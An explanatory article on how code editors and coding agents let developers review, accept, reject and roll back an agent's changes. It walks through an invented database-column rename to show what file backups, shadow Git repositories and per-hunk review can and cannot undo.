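# Checkpoints, rollback and in-editor review of coding agents' changes

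## What a coding agent changes and where a developer can step in

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Given a written instruction, it reads a project's files, changes them, runs commands, checks the results and tries again if something fails. Since late 2024, makers of code editors, the applications in which programmers read and write code, have built agents into their products. Two examples are Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which Microsoft publishes and which hosts GitHub's Copilot agent, and Cursor. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build that November, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

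An agent can rewrite files faster than most people can read them, so these editors also supply controls over its work. In-editor review means reading the agent's changes in the editor and choosing which to accept. A checkpoint is a saved state of the files, the conversation with the agent, or both, and is unrelated to the checkpoints engineers save while training a model. Rollback means returning to a checkpoint. How much a developer can undo with these controls depends on what the agent did, which can include much more than editing files.

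### Inside one turn

A turn is everything the agent does in response to one prompt. The language model can only produce text, so the program around it, which developers call the harness, gives it tools, such as functions for reading a file, searching the project or running a command in the terminal. To use a tool, the model writes a request. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another request or replies to the developer, which ends the turn.

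A turn can include dozens of these steps. In version 0.46 of Cursor, the agent stopped after 25 tool calls and waited for the user to press "continue", according to Cursor's changelog entry *Reliability, Keyboard Shortcuts & Early access opt-in*. Two versions earlier, the agent had gained the ability to read exit codes, the numbers that show whether a command succeeded, and to fix errors found by a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes). VS Code's agent also runs terminal commands and a project's tests. With VS Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), it began asking the developer whether to keep waiting when a command took longer than 20 seconds.

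VS Code's current documentation page *Review and revert agent changes* lists several ways an agent can change files: editing tools, terminal commands, scripts and MCP tools (functions that outside programs offer to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol). An edit tool is a function the agent calls to change a file directly. The call names the file and includes the new text, so the editor has the exact change before it is made. With a shell command, the editor has only the command and its printed output, and would have to compare the whole folder before and after to find out which files changed. VS Code's list of edits awaiting review includes only those made with supported edit tools.

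### An invented example: renaming a column

Suppose an online shop has a `customers` database table with a `phone` column. The shop is about to store a second phone number for deliveries, so a developer asks the agent to rename `customers.phone` to `contact_phone` throughout.

The agent searches the project for the old name and uses its edit tool to change it in 14 places across 6 files. Nine test files also contain the old name, always in the same form, so the agent rewrites them all with one search-and-replace command in the shell. It installs a package that the new code needs. It runs a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, on the development database, the developer's practice copy with 1,200 customer rows. The tests pass. The agent then sends one request to a staging service, a test version of the live system on a server elsewhere in the company, to check whether other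 software accepts the new field name. Then it reports that the rename is finished.

Like most software projects, the shop's keeps its history in Git, a version-control program. The working folder is the project's files as they stand on disk at this moment, finished or not. The staging area (no relation to the staging service) is the selection of changes that the developer has picked out for the next commit, and a commit is a lasting snapshot of the project with those changes included, to which Git can return later. A diff is a comparison of two versions of a file that lists the lines that differ. One contiguous block of removed and added lines in a diff is a hunk, and one of the 14 hunks in the rename might look like this:

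```
@@ -41,7 +41,7 @@
     return Customer(
         id=row["id"],
         name=row["name"],
-        phone=row["phone"],
+        phone=row["contact_phone"],
         email=row["email"],
         country=row["country"],
     )
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks its replacement. Git prints the unchanged lines around them for context. A reader who checks only this hunk will find nothing wrong, but the program will fail here if the database still has a column called `phone`, and no diff of this file shows whether it does.

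When the turn ends, all the file changes are in the working folder, and the agent has not staged or committed any of them. Git reports fifteen changed files, plus probably the file that lists the project's packages. It doesn't distinguish the six files that the agent edited with its tool from the nine that it rewrote from the shell. It also can't distinguish the agent's changes from uncommitted edits the developer made by hand an hour earlier. Aider, an agent that runs in the terminal, deals with this by committing constantly. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the agent first commits whatever the developer had left uncommitted in a file, then commits each of its own edits separately, and an `/undo` command reverses its changes. These ordinary commits serve as checkpoints. Most editors keep their checkpoints separate from Git, but Cursor and Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude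 Code, both tell users to keep using Git for permanent history.

### Five kinds of state

The rename has affected far more than source code. "State" here means anything that holds a value the agent's work could alter. It helps to sort state by location, because each location has its own way to undo changes, if it has one.

| Kind of state | In the rename | What could bring the earlier version back |
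|---|---|---|
| Project files | 6 files edited, 9 rewritten, 1 package installed | Git, for files already committed; the editor's own saved copies |
| Conversation | The prompt, the tool results, the agent's final report | The editor's chat history |
| Running processes | A local web server the developer started that morning, still running the old code | A restart, once the files are right |
| Databases | The column's name in a table of 1,200 rows | A reverse migration or a backup |
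| Outside services | One request to the staging service | Whatever that service provides |

The conversation belongs in this list because the model works from it. If the developer restores the files but not the conversation, the next turn starts from a record in which the agent has already renamed the column, and the model may well build on work that no longer exists. Claude Code therefore lets the developer restore the code, the conversation or both. Cline, an agent that runs as an editor extension, offers the same three choices.

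The local server has the reverse problem. Nobody edited it, but the agent's migration has probably broken it, because the server still queries the database for a column named `phone`. A developer who relies on the list of changed files would have no reason to suspect it.

A side effect is any result of an agent's action other than an edit made through its edit tools. The migration and the staging request are side effects, and so are the nine test files, even though they are ordinary text in the project folder and Git shows them like any other change.

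### When a developer can intervene

A developer can step in before an action, after an edit, at the end of the session, or after a failure. The later they step in, the more they know about the consequences, but the more work it takes to repair a mistake, starting from none before an action.

With action approval, the harness shows the command it is about to run, or the resource it is about to use, and waits for permission. In the rename, the developer could have read the migration command and refused it, or asked for a backup first. Because a prompt before every command soon becomes tiresome, VS Code lets developers write patterns that approve some actions in advance. One sample rule withholds automatic approval from every `Remove-Item` command, which deletes files in Microsoft's PowerShell. A sample setting for edits approves all of them except those to JSON files in the `.vscode` settings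 folder and to `.env` files, where projects often keep passwords. A developer can also redirect an agent that is already working. VS Code's beginner guide, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, explains that a steering message takes effect once the current tool call has finished. If the shell command is already rewriting the nine test files when the developer sends a steering message, the command will finish all nine before the agent reads the message.

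After an agent edits a file, the editor may show a pending edit, which is a change already written to disk that still awaits the developer's decision. Keep clears the pending mark, and Undo restores the earlier text. Because the change is already on disk, a developer who runs the program or the tests is running the agent's version. In the rename, the tests passed on 14 hunks that no one had looked at. The word "pending" misleads people about this, and Microsoft's own guide for beginners says that changes are not saved until the developer accepts them, which the newer documentation contradicts. VS Code offers Keep and Undo in Copilot sessions in the main editor window. Sessions there that use Anthropic's Claude harness or OpenAI's Codex harness show the saved changes as diffs, without those controls.

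At the end of the session, the developer can read all the changes as one diff. VS Code shows the number of changed files above the chat box, and the developer can open them all from there. If the agent worked on a remote machine, its changes arrive as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a project, with a page for comments. Reading all the changes together gives the developer a chance to notice that the tests passed partly because the agent had just rewritten nine test files.

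The last chance to step in comes after something has visibly gone wrong, perhaps the next day, when a colleague's script queries the development database for `phone` and crashes. The developer then has to choose how far back to go. According to VS Code's documentation, Undo reverts pending edits and leaves the conversation as it is. Editing an earlier request reverts file changes made from that request onward and sends the new wording. Restoring a checkpoint returns the affected files to their state at that checkpoint and removes the later conversation. For databases, deployments and other outside systems, the documentation refers developers to the recovery controls of the service concerned.

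### How the controls arrived

Before Cursor had an agent, its *v0.2.16* (2023), released on May 17, let users accept or reject parts of a proposed change from the keyboard. On October 29, 2024, GitHub (2024) previewed multi-file editing in VS Code, with Copilot's edits applied directly in the editor for review. VS Code's *November 2024 (version 1.96)* (2024) added controls for stepping through all the changes and accepting or discarding them. Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024) introduced an early version of its first agent, which could use the terminal, on November 24. The next version, 0.44, wrote the agent's changes to disk automatically and preserved checkpoints when the user reloaded the editor. GitHub (2025) announced a release that included Copilot's agent mode on February 6, 2025, and on March 6 GitHub (2025) renamed the review buttons from Accept and Discard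 to Keep and Undo. The editor Zed added preview cards for its agent's diffs on April 24, according to its *Releases* (2025). On August 7, 2025, VS Code added checkpoints, on by default, and support for Git worktrees, which are additional working copies of a repository in separate folders. VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) added confirmation for edits to sensitive files on September 11. On March 4, 2026, Zed (2026) began letting users undo a rejection of all an agent's changes. In April, according to TechSifted's *Cursor 3 Is Out and xAI Is Now Powering Its Next Model* (2026), Cursor reorganized its application around a window for launching agents.

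### Four views of where control belongs

Developers and toolmakers disagree about which of these moments to rely on most, and most of their views fall into four groups. Some think the developer should read each change and accept or reject it, since a single hunk is small enough to judge properly. Others would let the agent run without interruption and return to a checkpoint if the result is bad. Cline suits this approach because it saves a snapshot after every tool use. A third group prefers session-level review, where the developer reads all the finished work together, because a change in one file often makes sense only next to the changes in the others. The last group would contain the agent in a copy of the environment, with its own files and perhaps its own database, and let nothing out until the developer approves.

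Where to step in is partly a matter of taste, but much of it depends on facts that people can check. Letting the agent run is much harder to justify if restoring a checkpoint doesn't revert the nine test files. The migration and the staging request may have effects outside the project folder that nobody can undo, and a copied environment prevents this only if the copy can't reach the real staging service. Reading each hunk and reading the combined diff both assume that developers read what they accept, which is far from certain when an agent delivers fifteen files at once. If many developers don't, it is also unclear whether a better review interface would make them read more carefully.

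## The case for accepting or rejecting each change

Developers who want to accept or reject each change need an editor that shows every hunk separately and can reverse one without disturbing the rest. Editors do this by saving each file's earlier text as a baseline and comparing the file with it after every edit. That comparison determines what Keep and Undo can do and explains some of their puzzling behavior.

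### From edit to hunk

Zed publishes its source code, so anyone can read how it tracks an agent's edits. Most of the logic is in one file, *action_log.rs*, and it works in five steps:

1. The agent reads a file, and Zed copies the text at that moment into a baseline.
2. The agent's edit tool changes the text, and the editor saves the file.
3. Zed compares the baseline with the new text line by line. Each block of lines that differs becomes a hunk on a list of unreviewed edits.
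4. The editor draws the hunks in the open file, with buttons to accept or reject each one.
5. If the developer accepts a hunk, Zed copies the new lines into the baseline. If the developer rejects it, Zed copies the old lines from the baseline into the file and saves it.

Here is the line from the column rename as it goes through these steps, with VS Code's names for the two buttons:

| Moment | Baseline | File on disk | Hunk on screen |
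|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has read the file | `row["phone"]` | `row["phone"]` | No |
| Agent has edited it | `row["phone"]` | `row["contact_phone"]` | Yes |
| Developer clicks Keep | `row["contact_phone"]` | `row["contact_phone"]` | No |
| Developer clicks Undo instead | `row["phone"]` | `row["phone"]` | No |

Keep leaves the file as it is and updates only the baseline for the diff, so in the next turn the developer sees only what is new. A user of Antigravity, Google's code editor for agents, reported that this had failed in *[Bug] Diff pane accumulates all session changes instead of resetting after accept?*. After the user accepted a one-line edit, the diff showed three more edits as four changed lines, and two more after that as six. In a long session, a developer would have to reread everything they had already accepted.

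Because hunks come from comparing two texts, they don't always match the agent's individual edits. Two edits on neighbouring lines become one hunk with one pair of accept and reject buttons. Agents' edits tend to cluster. *Trellis* (2026), a paper on checking an agent's code with a compiler as the agent works, reports a median distance of a few hundred bytes between edits, in files of tens of kilobytes.

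A new file has an empty baseline, so the whole file is one hunk. Zed treats an existing file the same way if the agent overwrites it with the tool for creating files, and it restores all of the old text if the developer rejects the change. The developer then can't keep some changes and reject others without editing the file by hand.

### When the developer or a formatter edits the same file

Developers often fix a pending hunk by typing over it, so the editor needs a rule for attributing text to the developer or the agent. In Zed, a developer's edit outside any pending hunk goes straight into the baseline and isn't shown for review, while an edit inside a pending hunk becomes part of it. In one test in *action_log.rs*, a simulated agent rewrites lines 2 and 3 of a five-line file. A simulated user then types a letter in line 1 and another in line 4, and the review still shows only the agent's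 hunk. When the user types a letter in line 2, Zed adds it to that hunk.

If a developer corrects code in an agent's hunk and then rejects the hunk, Zed also deletes the correction, because it replaces all the lines in the hunk with the old ones. The developer can undo the rejection to restore the correction, but only if they notice it is gone.

Rejecting a new file is harder if the developer has typed in it since the agent created it. When the developer clicks Reject, Zed leaves the file in the project but stops tracking it, so no mark shows that it is still there. Zed's programmers wrote in a code comment that they weren't sure "how to disentangle edits made by the user from edits made by the AI".

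Zed's log attributes every change to either User or Agent, and any change that the agent's tools haven't reported goes under User. Changes made by a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, often on every save, would therefore seem to count as the developer's own. If the formatter re-indents a line inside a pending hunk, the line stays pending, but if it rewraps a long line elsewhere, the new layout goes into the baseline and the developer is never asked about it. This rarely does harm, since formatters are supposed to leave a program's behaviour alone, but the list of pending edits can omit lines that changed during the turn.

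### Pending edits and Git

Users are still surprised that a pending edit is already on disk. In *Why does Cursor apply diffs immediately before the user accepts them?*, someone rebuilt their app and found the agent's changes running while the editor still showed Keep and Undo. Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor worked this way.

This raises the question of what Keep is for. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, ivan_terrible asked Google's staff how accepting an edit in Antigravity differed from ignoring it, since edits that nobody had accepted still went into a Git commit. The staff member had said that Accept integrates the proposed change into the file, which doesn't fit what the user saw. The file ends up the same whether the user accepts the edit or ignores it.

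In VS Code, Keep doesn't stage or commit anything, so a developer who has kept all 14 hunks of the rename still has to do both. However, staging a change in the editor's Source Control view automatically keeps the matching pending edits, according to VS Code's documentation. Zed clears the review marks from an agent's changes once the developer commits them, and a comment beside that code reads "assume the user wants to keep it".

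That assumption is reasonable for a developer who reads a single hunk before staging it, but one who stages every changed file at once out of habit also clears all 14 marks.

### The users' argument

The strongest requests for per-change control come from Cursor users who think they have lost it. In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a paying customer explained that they had chosen the product because it showed every change in red and green lines, with a button beside them to approve or discard it in one click. "It felt safe to let the Agent work," they wrote. The editor now gave them one button for the whole conversation, labeled "Review +1181 -413" (1,181 lines added and 413 removed). They described highlighting changes without letting the user decide on each one as "show me damage after the fact".

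Another customer in the thread said that the agent often "does 90% of the code correct but 1 or 2 changes are wrong", and that only the missing buttons kept them from moving to Cursor's new agent window. A staff member answered that per-change control still existed, but that the new window puts session-level review first. VS Code's beginner guide also makes the case for per-change control. If an agent makes ten changes to a file and gets one wrong, the guide recommends keeping the other nine and undoing that one.

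The alternatives do take more work in that situation. If the developer goes back to a checkpoint, the nine good changes disappear with the bad one. If they ask the agent to fix the tenth change, they have to wait for another turn and then check that it left the other nine alone. Undo takes one click and no further work from the model.

Other users care more about understanding the code. In *Restoring Inline Functionality*, a user wanted to edit, approve or refuse changes in pieces of one to five lines, but could only approve or refuse a whole file and had to switch between the diff and the file to understand an edit. *Code review specific to the agent thread* complains that the new design "nudges people to blindly accept code".

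A bug in February 2026 showed how much people relied on in-editor diffs. According to reports in *Only some diffs are shown whhen agent makes changes*, Cursor was marking only the first of an agent's changes and applying the rest unmarked. One user could accept or reject a few import lines, but not the code below them, which was the main part of the change. Someone in the thread called the diffs "The most valuable feature in Cursor for me". A staff member later said the thread had about 6,000 views and 386 likes.

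The posts show that some developers let an agent do more because they can undo its work in small pieces. That is a sensible reason to delegate if the pieces really can be undone. But the posts come from people annoyed enough to write them, and the number of likes can't show that reviewing hunk by hunk catches more mistakes.

The customer who wanted the old buttons back also asked for a clear line between edits in preview and edits on disk, but a developer can make small, reversible decisions without that separation. In *Feature request*, a user of OpenAI's Codex asked for buttons on each block and for the editor to write only accepted blocks to the real files. They believed that Copilot already worked that way in VS Code. They soon withdrew the request because they found that Git could do most of what they wanted. After Codex edits the files, they open the Git diff in VS Code and choose Stage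 Block for each change they want and Revert Block for each one they don't.

Git's staging area then serves as the baseline. This method also shows files that the agent changed from the shell, which the editor's own list omits. But Revert Block also deletes the developer's own unstaged edits, because Git doesn't distinguish them from the agent's.

### Deciding before the write, or by the file

Some files are risky to change even briefly. A JSON file in the `.vscode` folder can hold editor settings, so an edit there may take effect as soon as the agent saves it, and clicking Undo may be too late. For such files, the approval patterns in VS Code's settings make the editor show the proposed diff and wait for permission before saving. Kiro, an editor from Amazon Web Services, has a similar feature called protected paths, according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*.

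Other tools can ask before every write. Codex in read-only mode requests approval before it edits a file. According to Zed's *Agent Panel*, Zed asks for approval before any tool action by default. Cursor's staff told the unhappy customer that the agent should ask before applying changes when Auto-Run is off.

When an agent asks before making each edit, the edit stays a preview and reaches the disk only if the developer accepts it. A refusal leaves nothing to clean up, and the developer's running program never executes code they haven't seen. However, the agent has to wait for an answer each time, and the developer may have to judge an edit before the edits it relies on exist. *Trellis* points out that a change may take several edits before the project compiles again. The order of edits can also matter. *MultiFixer* (2026), a paper on repairing bugs that need changes in several places, describes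 a real Java bug in which someone has to write a function that opens a file stream before correcting the faulty line that should call it. A developer who saw only the corrected line would have good reason to refuse it, since the function wouldn't exist yet.

In Kiro's Supervised mode, the agent writes its edits and then stops for review after each turn that changes files. Kiro used to show the whole file, but now divides the changes into hunks that the developer can accept, reject or discuss separately (*New Spec Workflows, Hunk-Based Edits, Task Hooks, and MCP Prompts*).

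JetBrains, which makes a family of code editors, chose larger units for its agent Junie. According to JetBrains' *Diffs and review* (2025), Junie lists the changed files when it finishes, and the developer can revert them one at a time before accepting or rejecting the result as a whole. For the files the agent edited with its tool in the rename, that means six decisions instead of 14, and no file can end up half old and half new.

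But a file can contain unrelated changes, and a single change can span several files. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can divide one large combined patch into sensible commits. In one example, a fix for a timeout touches several files, and one of them, `session.py`, also contains unrelated restructuring. A developer who accepts or rejects whole files would have to keep or revert the restructuring together with the part of the fix in `session.py`, and could keep that part while reverting the rest of the fix in the other files.

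### Fourteen hunks and 16,384 versions

Reviewing by hunk avoids the trouble with `session.py`, but it makes it easier to split up changes that belong together. The agent's rename left 14 hunks, and the developer can keep or undo each one, which allows 2^14 = 16,384 versions of the project. The agent tested at most one of them, the version with all 14 hunks in place. A developer who undoes one or two hunks, the situation the Cursor customer described, ends up with one of 14 + 91 = 105 versions that nobody has run.

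Accepting some hunks and rejecting others causes little trouble when the hunks are unrelated. A corrected comment in one file can't break a log message in another. Problems arise with dependent hunks, where one works only if another is also in place.

*Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) analyses four hunks from a commit to TiDB, an open-source database. Three, spread over two files, add a parameter, `maxChunkSize`, to a function. They depend on each other because the function's definition and the calls to it have to match. The fourth uses the new parameter to set a value, apparently inside the same function. If so, only three of the 16 ways to keep or undo the hunks leave code that compiles: undoing all four, keeping only the first three, or keeping all four.

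The rename leaves fewer working combinations because the agent has already run the migration. Suppose 11 of the 14 hunks name the column in running code and the other three are in comments. Undoing any of the 11 leaves code that refers to a column the development database no longer has. The developer can keep or undo each of the three comment hunks, so 2^3 = 8 of the 16,384 possible versions work. Undoing all 14 hunks works only if the developer also reverses the migration.

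An undone hunk can also break another file. Suppose that two of the 11 hunks look like this, the first in `columns.py` and the second in `export.py`:

```
-PHONE = "phone"
+CONTACT_PHONE = "contact_phone"
```

```
-    number = row[columns.PHONE]
+    number = row[columns.CONTACT_PHONE]
```

The developer reads the second hunk, sees that it uses the new name and clicks Keep. Then they reach the first hunk, decide the constant didn't need renaming and click Undo. `export.py` now refers to `columns.CONTACT_PHONE`, which no longer exists. Because the example is in Python, the program still starts but fails when somebody runs the export. Neither file has a pending mark any more, so the review looks complete.

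Each decision was defensible for someone reviewing one hunk at a time. In a language like Go, which TiDB is written in, the compiler checks such references and would have caught the mistake before the program ran. In Python, the developer would need a type checker, a linter that looks across files, or a test that runs the export.

The case for per-change control still holds, because rerunning the tests after the last click takes little effort. But the nine-out-of-ten argument is strongest when the tenth change is independent of the others, such as a stray debugging line, an unwanted comment, or tidying that nobody asked for. The Cursor users give no figures for how many of the changes they rejected were of that sort. In a rename, most of the hunks depend on one another, so telling the agent what is wrong and letting it adjust every affected file is usually safer than undoing one hunk.

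An editor could also group an agent's changes by purpose, with one Undo button for the timeout fix and another for the restructuring. *AtomicCommitBench* reports that current agents can already group hunks this way across files, well enough to turn a combined patch into a useful draft series of commits. The groupings are still drafts, and one likely error is to put a supporting hunk with the nearest edit in the text instead of the edit it supports.

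It also matters whether the agent knows that the code has changed. Undo in VS Code leaves the conversation as it is, so the model may use `CONTACT_PHONE` again in its next turn. Zed tracks files that have changed since the model last read or edited them. According to notes in its code, this is meant to let the editor notify the model about the user's edits. Google's staff told ivan_terrible that Reject in Antigravity tells the agent its suggestion was wrong. Where a tool doesn't do this, the developer can tell the agent in the next prompt.

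### What a click on Keep records

It would be useful to know which hunks a developer has read, but editors record very little about that. When a developer accepts an edit, Zed can send its makers an event named "Agent Edits Accepted", which includes the agent, the session, the programming language and the number of lines added and removed. It doesn't include how long the hunk was on screen or whether the developer ever scrolled to it. Clicking the button that accepts everything sends an event with the same fields for each file. The line counts add up to the same totals whether a developer spends 20 minutes reading the 14 hunks or accepts them all unseen in a second.

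Accepting or rejecting a change is also very quick. In Visual Studio, which is a separate product from VS Code, Tab accepts a change and Alt+Delete rejects it, according to Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot Edits?*. VS Code jumps to the next pending change after each decision unless the developer turns that off. This helps careful reviewers, but it also lets a developer get through 14 hunks in 14 clicks without reading them carefully.

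A pending mark can also disappear without anyone clicking Keep. Staging or committing the changes clears it, and in VS Code's older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, developers can set the editor to keep pending edits automatically after a delay. The documentation advises developers who use this setting to review the changes before committing them.

Bugs can also remove the review marks. In *Re-sync Keep/Undo review UI after branch switch without re-applying agent edits*, a Cursor user reported that after they switched Git branches, the agent's changes were still in the files but some files had lost their Keep and Undo buttons. Another user lost pending reviews when they restarted the editor. In *Review of changes done in Agent/Chat window disappears after Cursor restart*, staff replied that reviews should survive a restart and suggested clicking Keep or Undo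 on the files before closing Cursor until the cause was found. A developer who follows that advice may click Keep on files they have not yet reviewed.

VS Code's Agents window shows diffs without Keep and Undo, but developers can select "Mark as Reviewed" on a file. The mark clears if the developer or the agent changes the file again. It comes closer than Keep or Undo to recording that someone read the change, but developers can still click it without reading. Studies of developers' behavior would be needed to show whether they read first.

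## The case for letting the agent run and restoring a checkpoint

A developer who reads every hunk spends time on an agent's correct changes as well as its wrong ones. If going back is easy enough, they may do better to let the agent finish, look at the result and discard it if it's bad. Cline tells its users that with checkpoints they no longer have to study each change before approving it, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero".

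Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a workflow in which the developer turns on automatic approval for edits and commands, lets the agent work through the whole task, and then reviews the result. If something is wrong, they restore the last good checkpoint and write more specific instructions. They review only once, and they needn't read the code of an attempt that plainly failed.

Letting the agent run can save time, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that reading an agent's changes takes 10 minutes a turn, while a quick check that the program works takes two. Suppose also that one turn in five is bad enough to throw away, and that restoring the checkpoint and writing a better prompt takes five minutes. A developer who reads every change then spends an average of 11 minutes a turn, and one who only does the quick check spends three.

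Easy undo also lets developers ask for alternatives. Cline suggests trying several solutions to one problem, comparing their checkpoints and restoring the best. Developers who have to approve each hunk as it arrives have little reason to request several versions and keep only one.

A restore brings back only what the checkpoint contains. Toolmakers build checkpoints in two main ways, by copying individual files or by recording the whole project folder.

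### Copying files before each edit

Claude Code uses file backups, which are checkpoints that copy only the files the agent's edit tools are about to change. Anthropic explains the sequence in a guide for programmers who build their own software on the agent:

1. The developer sends a prompt, which becomes the restore point.
2. Before an edit tool changes a file, Claude Code copies the file's current contents.
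3. The tool writes the new text to disk.
4. If the developer later rewinds to that prompt, Claude Code puts the copied contents back into the files the agent modified and deletes the files it created.

The copies take up little space, and the method doesn't need Git. However, the developer can't return to the middle of a turn, because only prompts are restore points.

Claude Code keeps these copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. When it discards an older checkpoint, it deletes any copies that no remaining checkpoint uses. The exception is the first copy of each file, which its VS Code extension needs as the baseline for showing the session's changes. By default, Claude Code also deletes all of a session's copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. A developer who tries to rewind after that may see the message "No files were restored".

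Similarly, VS Code takes a snapshot of the workspace files that a request affects before processing it. According to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, the Kiro editor copies a file each time one of the agent's built-in tools modifies it. Kiro warns that a restore also discards any later changes the developer makes to that file by hand or with a formatter.

In 2026, GitHub switched Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, to file tracking. In June, GitHub described a rewind that returned the whole repository to a recorded commit and branch, deleted every file created since, and reverted the developer's own edits along with the agent's. By September, it described one that restores only the files Copilot changed, skips any that no longer match what Copilot last wrote, and works in folders without Git. The September page still includes the old warning that rewinding reverts the entire workspace, which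 contradicts the new description.

### Recording the whole folder in a hidden repository

The other design relies on Git's storage. Git saves each version of a file under a hash, a long number computed from the file's contents, so it stores identical contents only once. A tree records a whole folder at one moment as a list of file names with their hashes. A commit is a tree with a message, a date and a link to the commit before it.

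A shadow Git repository is a separate, hidden repository that records the project folder without touching the project's own history. The tool keeps the repository's data somewhere outside the project and points Git at the project folder as the place where the files are. In outline, with invented paths and a shortened hash, the commands look like this:

```
export GIT_DIR=~/.agent/shadow
export GIT_WORK_TREE=~/shop

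git init                        # once, to create the repository
git add .                       # collect the current files
git write-tree                  # save them as a tree, here 9f3c
git diff --name-only 9f3c -- .  # list files that differ from it now
git checkout 9f3c -- export.py  # bring back one file
```

*Undo and Redo*, OpenOxide's study of how several agents implement undo, describes how the open-source agent OpenCode reverts changes, based on its source code. OpenCode records a tree before each turn. To revert, it checks each changed file out of that tree. If a checkout fails, it looks for the file's name in the tree. A missing name means the file didn't exist when OpenCode recorded the tree, so OpenCode deletes the file.

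A tree includes changes from any source. The *snapshot* package (pkg.go.dev, 2026) follows OpenCode's model, and its documentation lists edit tools, shell commands and the developer's own typing among the sources of changes it captures. For an agent that does much of its work in the shell, this is the main advantage over file backups.

Docker Agent also stores trees without commits, according to Docker's *Snapshots*. Cline makes real commits in a hidden repository in VS Code's storage folder. Alex Buzunov, a developer, found the repository while trying to learn how Cline could show one task's changes in a project full of unrelated edits. Buzunov explains in *Cline's Backroom Git* that Cline shows a single step by comparing one checkpoint commit with the one before it. For a whole task, it compares the last checkpoint with the commit just before the task's first. Buzunov could reproduce both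 comparisons with ordinary Git commands and save a task's changes as a patch file.

Tools restore from commits in slightly different ways. Roo Code's *Checkpoints* describes a hard reset, in which Git makes the shadow repository match the chosen commit exactly. The tool then copies all the files into the workspace. IBM's agent, Bob, uses the same two steps.

The tools differ more in how often they take a snapshot. Cline commits after every tool use, so three edits give three restore points. Its developers warn that frequent commits can take up a lot of storage and slow the agent down in very large projects. According to Kiro's *Checkpointing*, the command-line version of Kiro numbers a checkpoint for each turn and lists the tool calls beneath it, so 2.1 is the first tool call of turn 2. Docker Agent takes a snapshot at turn boundaries, and only if files have changed. Hermes Agent takes at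 most one snapshot per folder in each turn, just before the first edit or the first command from a list of destructive ones such as `rm` and `mv`, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*.

None of these tools records every file. Most projects have a `.gitignore` file that lists what Git should leave out, typically installed packages, build output and files with passwords. Docker Agent copies those rules into the shadow repository and also skips new files larger than 2 MiB. Roo Code follows them too and also excludes `.env` files, images, archives and database files, among others. Hermes skips files over 10 MB and won't snapshot a folder with more than 50,000 files, not counting excluded ones. Without such limits, one downloaded dataset could fill the disk with copies. But because of them, a tool can report a successful restore while some files stay as the agent left them.

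Conductor, a Mac application for running several coding agents, records even more of the project's state. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing* calls the file-backup method "leaky" and gives the example of an agent that installs a package, generates a migration, writes some code and stages it. Restoring from file backups reverts the code but leaves the updated package list, the migration file and the staged changes in place.

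Conductor therefore saves the current commit, a tree of the staging area and a tree of all the files, including untracked ones. It writes their three hashes into the message of another commit, which it keeps under a private name in the project's Git data, where ordinary commands don't show it. The company considered Git's `stash` command, which sets changes aside, but one form left out untracked files and another briefly changed the files on disk every turn.

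### Whose changes does a restore remove?

Recording the whole folder doesn't show who made each change. If two agents work in the same folder at once, Conductor can't undo one agent's work without undoing the other's. It also can't undo an agent's work without undoing a typo fix the developer made while the agent was running, so the tool needs a rule for work that isn't the agent's.

In the version of Codex that OpenOxide examined, undo overwrote any edits the developer had made since the turn, and a test in the source code showed that this was intended. Aider instead refused to undo a commit if any of its files had uncommitted changes. Nous Research tries to separate the agent's edits from the developer's in Hermes, which records each file's hash after its edit tools write to it. A restore skips any file whose contents no longer match the hash, unless the developer adds `--all` to the command.

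Files created after the checkpoint are a similar problem, because they could be the agent's or the developer's. By default, Kiro's command-line restore reverts modified files, brings back deleted ones and keeps new ones. With `--hard`, it also permanently deletes tracked new files. Codex recorded which untracked files existed before the turn, so undo could remove only the ones that appeared during it.

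### The rename under both designs

The shop's column rename took 14 edits with the edit tool, then five commands. The two designs save different amounts of that work.

Claude Code would make one checkpoint, at the developer's prompt, and copy six files. Cline would make up to 19, if the agent used a separate call for each of the 14 edits and for each of the five commands. A restore to the start of the turn would have these effects on the project's files:

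| Project files | File backup | Shadow Git repository |
|---|---|---|
| 6 files changed with the edit tool | Restored | Restored |
| 9 test files rewritten from the shell | Still use the new name | Restored |
| File that lists the project's packages | Still lists the new package | Restored |
| The installed package | Still there | Still there, if the project's ignore rules cover it |

File backups leave the developer with code that uses `phone` and tests that use `contact_phone`. They can restore the tests with Git if they had committed the earlier versions. The shadow repository restores all 15 files and the package list together, but the program still won't run until somebody reverses the migration.

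Cline's more frequent checkpoints also let the developer undo only part of the agent's work. The developer could restore the state after the 14th edit, which keeps the six edited files and undoes the test changes, and then ask the agent to update the tests one at a time.

In Hermes, a rule meant to protect the developer's changes can also leave the agent's changes in place. The snapshot would contain all nine test files as they were. But Hermes records only the writes the agent makes with its edit tools, so an ordinary restore would apparently skip the nine files as if the developer had changed them. The developer would have to notice them in the list of skipped files and run the restore again with `--all`.

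### Files, conversation or both

Whether to restore the files, the conversation or both depends on what went wrong. Cline suggests a use for each option:

- **Files only:** The code is wrong, but the discussion was useful and the agent can try again with what it has learned.
- **Conversation only:** The code is good, but the developer wants to try a different prompt from an earlier point.
- **Both:** The agent misunderstood the request, and the developer wants to start again from a clean state.

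Keeping the conversation gives the model information from the first attempt that it needs for the second, such as that the database driver doesn't support a feature. But the conversation also contains every edit that the restore removed, so, as after an Undo, the model may go on using `columns.CONTACT_PHONE` unless it reads the file again.

*CC*, Bitovi's guide to Claude Code, warns that the same thing happens when a developer rolls back changes with Git. Asking the agent to reread the files should prevent most of the trouble.

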